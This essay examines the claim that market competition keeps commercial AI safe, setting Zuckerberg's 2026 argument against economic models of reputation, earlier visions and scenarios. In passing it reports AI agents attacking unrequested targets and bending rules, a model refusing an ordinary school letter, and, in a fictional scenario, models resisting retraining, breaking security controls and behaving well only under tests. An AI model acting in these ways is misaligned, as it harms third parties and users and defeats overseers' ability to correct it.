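# The claim that market competition keeps commercial AI friendly

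## The argument and the five things it needs

Several leaders of AI companies expect market competition to make artificial intelligence benign. They argue that customers reward AI products that are helpful and safe and abandon the others. This claim is the market argument. Its plainest current statement comes from Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models.

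Zuckerberg made the argument on 15 September 2026 in a post on X, a sequel to an essay from the month before. He wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so companies have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, 2026). An agent is an AI program that takes actions, such as placing an order or editing files, while a plain chatbot only answers. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." A "lab" here is a company that develops AI models. Zuckerberg then added a second incentive, the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

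Three days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities together. One of his reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg replied that every company could set a safe pace by itself.

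The reply contains a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that companies have a commercial reason to make AI safe. The strong claim is that this reason is enough, and only the strong claim would make coordination unnecessary. Amodei agrees with the modest claim. He describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to make AI companies compete on safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that the strategy has brought in business because much of what Anthropic did to keep its models from causing catastrophes also made them more reliable and controllable, which large firms value. Amodei rejects the strong claim because he thinks commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, came close to asserting the strong claim on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He told a conference audience that a company that notices a safety problem should pause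 and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", with no need for new laws or a common slowdown.

### How companies train and sell a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The company runs the program over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers after each batch of guesses to improve later ones. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

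Much of the helpfulness comes from a later stage called preference training, in which the company adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate higher. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the company builds a scoring model, which assigns each answer a number *r*. A standard statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

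probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The company then has the chatbot produce many answers, scores them automatically and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For agents, companies add practice on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

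Once the product is released, the public rates it too. People press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, keep using the product or stop, and have conversations that the company may be able to train on. Meta's policies in August 2026 allowed it to train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, Meta AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), though Meta had recently added an incognito mode. Customers can therefore affect AI both by determining which company earns money and by providing reactions that shape the next version of the model more or less directly.

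Individuals pay AI companies a monthly subscription or use a free version, which can benefit the companies by turning some users into subscribers, carrying advertising or supplying data. Firms pay according to how much text the model processes or for each employee with access, and many build the model into their own products.

These arrangements require a distinction between three groups of people. The user is the person who talks to the AI, the customer is the person or firm that pays for it, and a third party is anyone else its use affects. Suppose a bank pays an AI company for an agent that handles queries about payments. The bank is the customer, and the account holder typing the query is the user. If the agent wrongly cancels a payment to a plumber, the plumber is a third party. Someone who pays for their own chatbot subscription is both user and customer, while someone on a free version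 is only a user.

The plumber's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. The textbook case is factory smoke. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm the smoke does to neighbours, so the price of the goods doesn't include that harm, and the factory emits more smoke than it would if it had to pay.

### Two meanings of alignment

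Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches either what people intend or what is good for them. An agent can do what its user intends and still harm the user or someone else, for example by following an instruction to buy a lottery ticket every hour until the user's account is empty, or by helping the user defraud a pensioner.

Zuckerberg's sentence is about the user's intention. He objects to agents that are misaligned "with them", the people using the agents, and that fail to do what those people ask. Kitson uses a broader definition, in which a system's goals and behaviour should match "what humans actually want it to do". This definition doesn't specify which humans, or what happens when they want different things. The benign AI that the market argument promises has to be good for its users and tolerable for everybody else. The argument therefore needs a further premise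 to get from alignment with users to AI that is also tolerable for everybody else.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Users choose which AI products to use, customers choose which to pay for, and both can switch or stop.
2. They prefer products that do what they ask without harming them, and they leave products that fail at this.
3. Companies that take care over alignment therefore gain revenue, and companies that neglect it lose revenue.
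4. Companies foresee this, so they spend money on alignment and hold a product back when it is not ready.
5. The spending works, and the systems behave better.
6. Careless companies improve or shrink, until well-behaved systems make up nearly all the AI in the world.
7. AI is therefore benign, for its users and for everyone else.

At step 4, liability gives companies another reason to spend and to wait. Zuckerberg's example also fits this step. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. He presented the delay as ordinary business that was "clearly the right thing for people and for us".

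Step 5 is a claim about engineering. Customers cannot reward a product that nobody knows how to build. Part of the disagreement with Amodei is about this, since he wants a slower pace to give alignment research another year or two. The other steps are claims about how a market works, and they hold only if the market has five features.

### The five conditions

1. **Buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones.** They need not understand the machinery. They do need a signal, from their own experience or from someone they trust, that a careless company cannot easily fake. Without it the careful company pays for its care and then has to sell at the same price as everybody else, and step 3 fails. Independent testers can supply such a signal. Zuckerberg asked in the same post for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators", although he recommended them for the quality of the work and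 did not mention buyers.

2. **What buyers reward is good for them.** People can know exactly what they are getting, like it, pay for it again and end up worse off. Cigarettes sold in vast numbers for decades after doctors had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. This condition connects the two meanings of alignment. A purchase is evidence of what somebody wanted at that moment, while the conclusion in step 7 is about what does people good.

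3. **Safety pays soon enough to beat speed.** Careful work takes time now, and the reward comes later, when trust has built up or a rival's product has failed in public. If a rival can use the interval to take the customers and keep them, the careful company may never collect. The Muse delay is evidence that one very rich company judged a few months affordable. Huang would go further: he called the choice between speed and safe products a false one, in which case the condition holds without any effort.

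4. **People whom a product harms can make the company pay.** Customers punish harm to themselves by leaving. A third party has no custom to withdraw, and so harm to third parties costs the company nothing unless they can sue, bring in a regulator or persuade the customers to care. This is the work that liability has to do in Zuckerberg's version of the argument. Without it the market can deliver AI that is excellent for users and bad for their neighbours.

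5. **Companies sell the systems that matter to people who can refuse them.** Customers have no say over a system that a company builds and keeps for its own use. They have little say where one person buys and another has to live with the purchase, as when an employer installs software to watch the staff, or where there is no real alternative. Zuckerberg's post touches on this as well. Meta, he wrote, was committing most of its computing power to serving people and not to racing towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and he urged other companies to do the same.

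The argument fails if any one of these conditions fails. Leaded petrol ran engines well and pleased the drivers who bought it for half a century, while the lead from their exhausts ended up in other people's blood. A condition can also be partly met. If buyers can judge some kinds of safety but not others, the argument holds for the kinds they can judge.

### A product that meets all five

All five conditions hold, or very nearly hold, for an electric kettle. A kettle can scald someone, give them a shock or start a fire. To keep it from boiling dry, a kettle usually has a small disc made of two metals that expand at different rates. Steam from the boiling water heats the disc, which snaps into a new shape and opens the circuit. A second cut-out under the element opens the circuit if somebody switches the kettle on empty.

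A kettle's owner can judge much of this at home. The owner will notice if the kettle does not switch itself off, and most owners will tell somebody. They cannot see the quality of the insulation, but testing bodies can check it, as can consumer magazines that test dozens of kettles for weeks and rank them.

Kettle buyers also want what is good for them, which is to heat water quickly without getting burned. No manufacturer has found a way to make a kettle more attractive by making it worse for its owner, and people don't become attached to a kettle and use it more than they meant to.

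Making a kettle safe takes little time, because engineers designed the cut-out long ago and the part is cheap. A rival who skips the tests might reach the shops a few months earlier and win a few months of sales, but the lead would not last. A household can switch brands the next time it buys a kettle without losing anything, and selling kettles early does not help a firm invent the next one faster. Returned goods and bad reviews would also arrive within the year.

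Suppose a faulty kettle burns down the flat next door. The neighbours never bought the kettle, but they are in a fairly strong position. Investigators can usually trace a fire to the appliance that started it, and in many countries anyone injured by a defective product can claim against the manufacturer, whether or not they bought it. The damage, though terrible for the family, is small enough for a manufacturer or its insurer to pay for. Much of this protection comes from public standards, recall powers and courts rather than from buyers' choices, and the kettle market works well partly because those institutions exist.

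People can easily refuse to buy a kettle, because a saucepan also boils water. The kettles on sale are also the only ones that matter to public safety, because no manufacturer keeps a far more powerful model at the factory for its own use, whose faults could hurt people who have never dealt with the firm.

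## How visions and scenarios rely on the market

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would reason as well as people by about 2040 and that fully automated companies would follow. These companies would still go bankrupt if they spent more than they earned. Their biggest expense would be tax, and most of their income would come from "choosy human customers". Ordinary goods would be too cheap to yield much profit, so most companies would have to keep offering something new. Companies that interested nobody would fail, and customers' choices would therefore steer the evolution of the robots.

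Moravec saw that customers could run out of money. Workers spend their wages on what other workers make, but robots don't buy things. If robots did all the work, money would stop flowing back to consumers, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. He proposed taxing the robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth", so that everybody would receive a public pension. Only humans would ever have the vote, and their main job as voters would be to protect the pension. In this scenario, customers have power over companies only as long as governments can tax those companies.

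Moravec also wanted protection that did not depend on companies' need for customers. He proposed that lawmakers require every automated company to build laws into its software, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where built-in rules forbid robots to harm people. Moravec's version might contain all of corporate law, with weights for settling conflicts between rules. He expected companies to interpret the rules creatively at first, so people would have to adjust them. Some clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue one, by refusing it services or by force, and others would make overgrown companies split up. The laws would also have to limit the powers that companies may sell to people, because some customers would pay for the means to hurt others, and a company that cared only about pleasing its customers would supply them.

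Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, and Elon University keeps an extract in its database of predictions. Platt suggested that a system is unstable if it needs extra rules to deal with robots that break the first rules. Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people wrote the laws.

Moravec also forecast that some companies could escape both laws and customers. High taxes would push companies' riskier research into space. If the parent company on Earth then failed, its space division, with no customers or taxes, could redesign itself until the inbuilt laws hardly mattered. Moravec hoped that such beings would stay decent, because a good reputation is valuable among immortals with long memories, but he thought those that fell behind would probably be eaten for their materials. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book, people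 on Earth would own the corporations only nominally and might end up like pets or animals in a nature reserve.

### Market acceptance and human values

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the market a larger part in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book about machines that outgrow human intelligence and merge with people. He described safeguards against molecule-sized self-replicating machines but conceded that these would not contain "strong AI", by which he meant machine intelligence at or above the human level. Such an AI would be clever enough to get round them. He wrote that no absolute protection exists. He thought the best course was an open free market in which technology advances in small steps and "each step is subject to market acceptance", because this would give technology the best chance of embodying widely held human values.

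Kurzweil called the argument subtle and did not explain how acceptance by buyers leads to good values. Presumably people try each new version and reject what they find objectionable, and developers build on what remains. That works if people can undo a bad step, but Kurzweil had just cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for the point that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time. His other reasons do not involve customers. He expected AI to become part of people's bodies and brains and so to share their values, and he thought that secret government programmes would drive development underground and make it more dangerous. Later in the book he recommended fostering liberty and tolerance in society now, hoping that AI would absorb them, and admitted that this was vague and "certainly not foolproof". For dangers from biotechnology he wanted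 tens of billions of dollars a year of public money. He relied on the market mainly where he thought no technical safeguard could work.

Guillaume Verdon described a more definite mechanism in 2023. Verdon is a physicist and a founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance faster. In the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argued that whoever deploys an AI system is liable, "or should be liable", for what it does. He reasoned that firms that build AI models into their products will not buy unreliable ones if they have to pay when a model does something terrible. The market therefore selects for AI that is reliable, safe and aligned, by which he meant that it does "what you want".

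Unlike Kurzweil's version, Verdon's also covers people outside the sale, because liability turns their injury into a cost for the customer, who then has a reason to shop carefully. But it needs a legal system that makes deployers pay, and Verdon's use of "should be" implies that the law may not yet do so. He was less keen on other rules because he feared that large companies would write them to suit themselves. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, read him proposals from a group of scientists that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. One was that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development money on safety. Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said that companies would spend whatever they needed to reach the reliability the market required. He thought independent auditors would appear without any law, since customers would want proof that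 a product was reliable.

Fridman objected that buyers don't have perfect information and that some sellers manipulate them. Verdon replied that this is why people need freedom of information, speech and thought. Those freedoms let buyers publish faults they discover, but they don't oblige a company to reveal faults that only its engineers know about.

Verdon also compared the market to the breeding of dogs from wolves: people keep running the AI models that are useful to them and stop running the rest. The comparison holds as long as people do the choosing. Elsewhere in the interview, he predicted that the world would converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information grows fastest. An AI might grow fast without being useful to anyone. When Fridman raised the possibility that AI systems would not need humans, Verdon answered that humans working with AI are a powerful combination,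 and that it was not clear to him that AI alone would displace it.

The writer Matthew Barnett made a more careful claim when GPT-4 was OpenAI's current model. He was replying to people who expected future AI to get its values from whichever team first builds a machine with general human abilities. He argued that companies generally cater to their customers, and that those that don't lose to rivals that do. Competition and the law were already shaping products like GPT-4, and he saw no strong reason for that to stop as models improved. Barnett made this conditional on somebody solving the technical problem of alignment, so that a company can give its AI the values customers want. Zuckerberg instead infers from what customers want that companies will solve that problem. Barnett also named developments that could weaken his case. The cost of training favours a few very large companies that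 competitors may be unable to displace, a government might take over AI development, and developers might become rich enough to have great political power.

If the market does work in this way, Barnett argued, it will produce AI that serves its buyers, and buyers mostly look after themselves. He cited 2019 figures in which a typical American household spent 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity. Few people would buy an AI that worked for humanity at large, just as few employers would hire a worker who served everyone except them. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but eat meat anyway, and Barnett expected them to put their own wants first when using obedient AI too. Even a market that worked perfectly could therefore produce AI that cares about other people, or animals, only as much as its owners do. He advised paying more attention to laws, institutions and market structure,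 and less to the virtues of particular company leaders.

### From billions of users to solved alignment

Zuckerberg set out his own version at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, a month before his September post. He proposed giving everybody a "personal superintelligence", an agent of more than human ability that works around the clock for one person. He complained that most AI companies use alignment to enforce a central set of values, and gave the example of a model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. Meta's agents would share their user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits.

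The essay's main argument about alignment has five steps:

1. People will not adopt an agent unless they trust it with sensitive details and tasks.
2. They will not trust an agent that acts against their interests.
3. Billions of people will therefore adopt such agents only if companies solve alignment.
4. So if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, companies have solved alignment to individuals' interests.
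5. This should be enough to create a balance of power that keeps the future safe.

Step 4 follows from step 3. The problem is step 3, because people do adopt products that work against their interests. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because their algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Billions of people use such feeds, many of them on Meta's own services. Rebutting Altman would require evidence of how feeds affect people, which the number of users doesn't provide.

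Zuckerberg asks for scrutiny as well as use, but a single user can scrutinise very little. If an agent did something seriously harmful on one in every million days that a person used it, a daily user would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see it. Among a billion daily users, the same fault would harm about a thousand people a day. The public could detect it if the victims noticed the harm and traced it to the agent, and somebody collected their reports. Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. This would give people a good reason to trust the agent with their secrets, but it would also make rare faults harder for Meta to find.

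Past use is also a poor guide to what an agent will do with powers it has never had. A bookkeeper who has handled petty cash honestly for years might still steal the company's reserves if given access to them. The proof in step 4 comes only after billions of people have adopted the agents, which is too late to help a company decide whether to release them. Early customers' complaints help improve many products, but they may not be able to repair a loss of human control over AI, which is the danger Zuckerberg applies the argument to.

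The essay also shifts between the two meanings of alignment. Zuckerberg defines it as helping people achieve their goals, while step 4 is about their interests. He later writes that "by definition" companies will need to have solved alignment before billions of people adopt and trust their agents. If an agent counts as aligned because people adopt it, the inference always holds, but it doesn't show whether the agent is good for them.

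### Many competing agents as a check

In step 5, Zuckerberg moves from agents that are loyal to individuals to a future that is safe for everyone. Against people who hope to perfect one benevolent AI, he argues that human values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to all. He would give agents to as many people and businesses as possible and let them check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win with a bad case, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superhuman ability to hack could enter almost any computer system, but if everybody had that ability, they would use it to repair the weaknesses.

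This reply deals with part of Barnett's worry. Zuckerberg expects selfish users with loyal agents, and he relies on rivalry among them to stop any user from getting too much of their own way. But the courtroom example depends on a judge and on rules that both lawyers must follow. Without them, two brilliant lawyers might only prolong the quarrel. Selling more AI agents does not provide an equivalent of the judge or the rules.

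Zuckerberg doesn't rely on equal agents where the danger is greatest. He writes that the people defending society against criminals must always have more power and resources, including more computing power and sometimes better models. For biological weapons, he recommends tighter control of dangerous materials, faster approval of cures, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Equal agents would not be enough here, because one person's agent cannot recall a virus that another person has released. Zuckerberg's essay uses only examples to address when rivalry makes agents serve people, a question that researchers also study with formal models of competing agents.

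He also cares who the customers are. He says that most other companies build AI for businesses, governments and other institutions, and that if those companies lead, the balance of power will favour institutions over individuals. So by his account, competition could produce AI that serves its paying customers very well and still lead to a bad outcome.

The argument is weakest where AI begins to improve itself. Zuckerberg says that a company that does not let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind, but that an AI that does improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. At that rate, 1% of the world's computing power running the improved AI would match the other 99%. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build so much computing capacity that they can stay competitive in self-improvement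 while devoting most of it to people's own goals. This would protect people only if their agents received the same improvements soon enough. Zuckerberg says that companies copy innovations within months, but he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". The safeguard depends on companies keeping a commitment about how they use their computers, and customers have no obvious way to enforce it. Zuckerberg adds that companies should watch what a self-improving AI is trying to do, and should coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour.

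Other parts of the essay rely on boards and governments. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them, because Zuckerberg did not think that he or anyone else should decide alone. He wanted other companies to adopt similar arrangements. AI companies would also give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair weaknesses in critical computer systems before release. But he opposed holding models back for review, and warned that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. If two months matter as much as he says, Meta gave up a lot by holding back Muse for several months.

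### What makes AI safe in two scenarios

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, dated 10 June 2025, describes a future in which very capable AI arrives and life remains recognisable. People in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes, while robots build more robots and discoveries come very quickly. Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any one person, company or country control too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within limits that society chooses, and society would adapt as it learned from its mistakes.

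Like Zuckerberg, Altman plans to distribute AI widely, but only after alignment is solved. Zuckerberg treats billions of users as evidence that companies have already solved it. Altman's remark about social media also makes it hard to read him as relying on customers to solve alignment, because the feeds succeeded commercially while working against what their users want in the long run.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the plan for solving alignment amounts to "solve alignment". He found nothing in it about how to do the technical work, or about how AI can serve what people collectively want while giving each user a great deal of freedom. He accepted the example of social media feeds but said the feeds are aligned with the companies that run them. In his view, everyone knows how to make them serve users much better and why the companies don't.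 If he is right, competition has failed to correct a fault that engineers could fix.

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (Rudolf, 2025), a longer and more detailed scenario from the same year, describes real companies releasing fictional models. Customers and competition both play a large part in it. Programmers and large firms adopt Anthropic's models, ordinary consumers prefer OpenAI's, and cheap AI-written software drives prices down. But the AI in the story is safe mainly because of research on corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to let people correct or retrain it, and not because of customers. By 2027 researchers know how to train a model either to allow or to resist retraining that would change its goal. Anthropic gives the method to OpenAI and Google, but the US State Department refuses its request to share it with Chinese companies.

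Researchers in the story also learn to change a model's goals by altering its internal workings. They take a model so determined to write a sad novel that it breaks through security controls to do so, and make it equally determined to write a happy one. Commercial or performance pressure works against two safeguards in the story. Anthropic first runs its most advanced model, Claude Epic, under strict controls, but later relaxes them, partly because the model has behaved well and partly because of pressure to release it at a competitive price. A technique that keeps models' written reasoning readable, so that people can follow what a model is doing, makes the models perform worse, and by 2027 the reasoning has on the whole become harder to read.

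Consumers in the story are badly placed to correct this. By 2025 the models are already so clever that most people can't tell them apart, and when Claude Epic arrives, the public and the government see it as just another model. OpenAI sells a model that can appear on screen as a talking face, and accepts that some users will become addicted. Some governments intervene instead. Australia and Canada keep under-16s away from AI companions that speak or look human, and South Korea bans personalised companions altogether.

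In Rudolf's scenario, competition provides one safeguard. A few AI programs earn enough money to pay for their own computers, but they struggle against businesses in which people and AI work together and deliberately take their customers. A rogue AI would face many capable rivals and find it hard to defeat them all. This is close to Zuckerberg's balance of power, though Rudolf puts much less weight on it. In Rudolf's account of the long run, the result depends on more than what owners want, even when their AIs obey them. Each action brings its owner more power or less, self-reinforcing patterns spread, and the world comes to depend on "what propagates fastest".

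Some readers questioned the research breakthrough. One asked whether the passage just declared corrigibility solved. Another agreed that it did and asked for the reasoning, because they suspected that models would soon recognise the tests for corrigibility and behave well only while taking them. Rudolf's scenario and Altman's essay both take for granted a technical success that Barnett openly assumes.

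### OpenAI's original objection to financial pressure

OpenAI's founders saw commercial pressure as something to avoid when they started the company in December 2015. Their announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), described a non-profit research company whose freedom from financial obligations would let it "better focus on a positive human impact". Its stated goal was to develop AI for the good of everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers included Altman, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

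OpenAI's founders shared much of the ideal that Zuckerberg put forward in 2026. They thought that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". But Zuckerberg expects that the need to win users will keep a company faithful to people's interests, while the founders expected a company to serve people better if it did not need to earn anything from them.

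OpenAI gave up that independence in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and hiring. It created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit, so that profit would not be the company's only purpose. OpenAI presented the change as a way to raise capital while still serving its mission.

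## How repeat custom rewards safe products, and what buyers must see

Around 1980, economists studied a general form of the disagreement between OpenAI's founders and Zuckerberg about how the need to earn money affects a company. They asked why a firm would make a good product if buyers can't judge it until they have paid. They answered that an honest firm can sell to the same people again, and they calculated how much those future sales must be worth to keep the firm honest.

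Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, began with a hypothetical market in which no court enforces promises about quality and owners care only about money. If a firm sells one buyer something worse than it promised, all buyers know by the next time they shop, and none of them trusts it again. Even so, firms in this market always cheat if the price only just covers the cost of making the good product, because they have no profit to lose when customers leave.

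Customers must therefore pay more than the good product costs to make, and the firm must expect them to keep doing so. The extra is the reputation premium, the profit per sale that a trusted seller would lose if buyers caught it cutting quality. Klein and Leffler compared it to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium repays a firm for building its reputation. A newcomer without a reputation has to sell good products at the price of bad ones and recover the loss later.

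### How large the premium must be

Suppose a company sells a product once a year at a premium P. Cutting quality for a year saves the company S, but there is a chance d that buyers find out within the year and leave for good. The yearly interest rate is r.

A company that keeps its reputation receives P every year from next year onwards. That income is worth P / r today, because a deposit of P / r would earn interest of P a year. Cutting quality brings in S now and puts P / r at risk, so the expected loss is d × P / r. The company does better by keeping quality up if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

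d × P / r ≥ S, which is the same as d × P ≥ r × S

The chance of detection times the premium must be at least the interest rate times the saving. The same condition applies to a company that plans to cheat every year until buyers catch it. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working version of Shapiro's article, contains an equation that leads to the same result. In that paper, competition among honest firms lowers the premium to the minimum that keeps them honest.

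With a premium of 10, a saving of 20 and an interest rate of 10%, the reputation is worth 100. The right-hand side of the condition is 2, so buyers must have at least a 20% chance of catching the company each year. If the chance is only 15%, cheating costs the company 15 on average and saves it 20. Small changes to the example can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance of detection needed |
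|---|---|
| None (premium 10, saving 20, interest 10%) | 20% |
| Rivals force the premium down to 5 | 40% |
| Rivals force the premium down to 2 | 100% |
| The company discounts the future at 30% a year | 60% |
| The company has a 20% chance each year of closing for other reasons | 75% |
| The company expects the premium to grow by 5% a year | about 10% |
| A legal minimum standard halves the saving | 10% |

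Price competition works against honesty here, because if rivals push the premium below 2, even certain detection won't keep a seller honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers prevent this. They know what a good product costs to make, so they refuse prices too low to keep the seller honest. Firms then compete through advertising, expensive signs or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These have little resale value, so the firm loses most of what it spent on them if customers leave, and customers who see them know this.

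Buyers of AI rarely know what it costs to develop a model carefully, so they often can't tell whether a cheap model comes from an efficient company or from one that skipped the safety work. Many users pay nothing, so the company risks only what it hopes to earn from them later. Much of what AI companies spend is also a weak guarantee of safety, because they could put what they bought to other uses if they lost users' trust. Katie Paul of Reuters reported that Meta forecast spending more than $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure. If users stopped trusting its AI, Meta could still use many of those chips for advertising or rent them out.

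Impatience also makes the condition harder to meet. The interest rate in it stands for anything that makes later profits count for less, including the firm's fear that it won't be around to collect them. Klein and Leffler worked through the extreme case, in which everybody knows which year will be the firm's last. The firm will cheat in that year because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has nothing to protect in the year before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so buyers never trust the firm. Trust can survive if buyers know that the firm will close some day but not when.

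A growing firm has more to lose, so the rapid growth in users and revenue at the leading AI companies is a good reason to expect them to protect their reputations. They also sell monthly subscriptions, and many business customers pay as they go, so a customer who notices a fault can leave almost immediately.

Shapiro found that a legal minimum standard helps reputation deter cheating, because it limits how far a dishonest firm can cut quality, and so how much the firm can save. The premium on the best products then falls, which benefits their buyers, though people who wanted the cheapest goods can no longer get them. Some rules that Huang considers unnecessary could therefore make the market argument more accurate.

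### Safety work that pays for itself

The condition assumes that a company saves money by cutting safety work, but sometimes the cuts would lose it money. People who work on AI safety call a measure an "alignment tax" if it makes a product slower, more expensive or less capable. They call it an "alignment windfall" if it helps with alignment and also raises profits within a year or so. For a windfall, the saving S is negative, so a company has reason to adopt the measure even if no buyer could detect its absence.

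Preference training is the best example, because it made OpenAI's models both safer and much easier to sell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared models before and after the training. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts less often and, when asked to be respectful, produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs. Jan Leike, who worked on the project, estimated that the method accounted for 5% to 20% of the model's total cost.

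An early version of GPT-4 shows roughly what companies would have to sell without such work. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested it for OpenAI, found that it would help with anything and was "totally amoral". It once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI trained the public version to avoid such answers, and few businesses would be likely to put the early version in front of their customers.

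Users' demands can also make AI safer as a side effect. Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, breaks a task such as a literature review into small steps that users can inspect. Its users want to check the work because they stake their reputations on what they publish, but breaking the task into steps also makes the system easier to supervise.

However, a company can adopt only the windfalls it knows about. Firms keep successful methods secret, and start-ups tend to look only a few months ahead. The idea also applies only to safety work that pays. Work that costs money and brings no quick return still depends on the reputation condition or on somebody outside the market.

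Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a company that wanted to win the race to very powerful AI would have to solve alignment first. He reasoned that society cares too much about safety to let anyone deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. A company also couldn't use a model across the economy unless it could ensure that the model obeyed the law. Existing training relies on people to judge a model's behaviour, so it fails when they can no longer follow what the model does. A company that hadn't solved alignment would then be unable to sell its model. Even if that happened in only half of possible futures, he thought, a solution would be enormously valuable.

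He expected the pressure to come from governments, journalists, company boards and employees as well as customers. He compared the situation to covid, when American society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020 and the country locked down a few weeks later. He thought the response to AI would probably be clumsy but quite possibly strong enough to stop a company that could say only that its system was "probably" safe.

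Aschenbrenner thought that companies were badly underinvesting in alignment, and he did not conclude that society could leave the problem to them. He wrote partly to tell them that alignment was in their interest. If he was right about the underinvestment, companies can overlook even a very large commercial incentive. Events since then are a mixed test of his claim. Paul noted that by September 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all caused unintended problems by bending rules and behaving unpredictably. Meta launched a new agent anyway. But Aschenbrenner's claim was about far more dangerous systems, and a public that tolerates a misbehaving shopping assistant might not tolerate misbehavior from those systems.

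### What buyers have paid for so far

Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, discussed the company's approach with the journalist Steven Levy in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025). *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Briefly's summary of WIRED's coverage, quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Anthropic publishes its models' limits and the tricks people have used to get round their safeguards, much as a car maker might publish crash tests. This disclosure is meant to give buyers confidence and create informal minimum standards that push other companies to build safer systems.

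No one asks for a slower or more expensive product either. Buyers have to choose between products that are better in some ways and worse in others, so it matters how much speed, capability or money they will give up for safety. Car buyers can compare safety ratings in a minute because independent organisations crash different makers' cars in the same way and publish the results. Buyers can learn less from an AI company's published tests of its own model. An informal standard also lacks the effect that Shapiro found in a legal one, because a careless firm can ignore it and stay on the market.

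Around that time, more than 300,000 start-ups, developers and companies were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, reports that the company's focus on safety appeals to corporate buyers, and a later Fortune article (2026) reports the same. These are reasonable judgments by journalists who follow the company, but sales figures alone can't show whether a bank that chooses Claude is paying for safety, for good computer code or for a model that follows instructions. A better test would offer buyers two models that differed only in safety and measure how much more they paid for the safer one.

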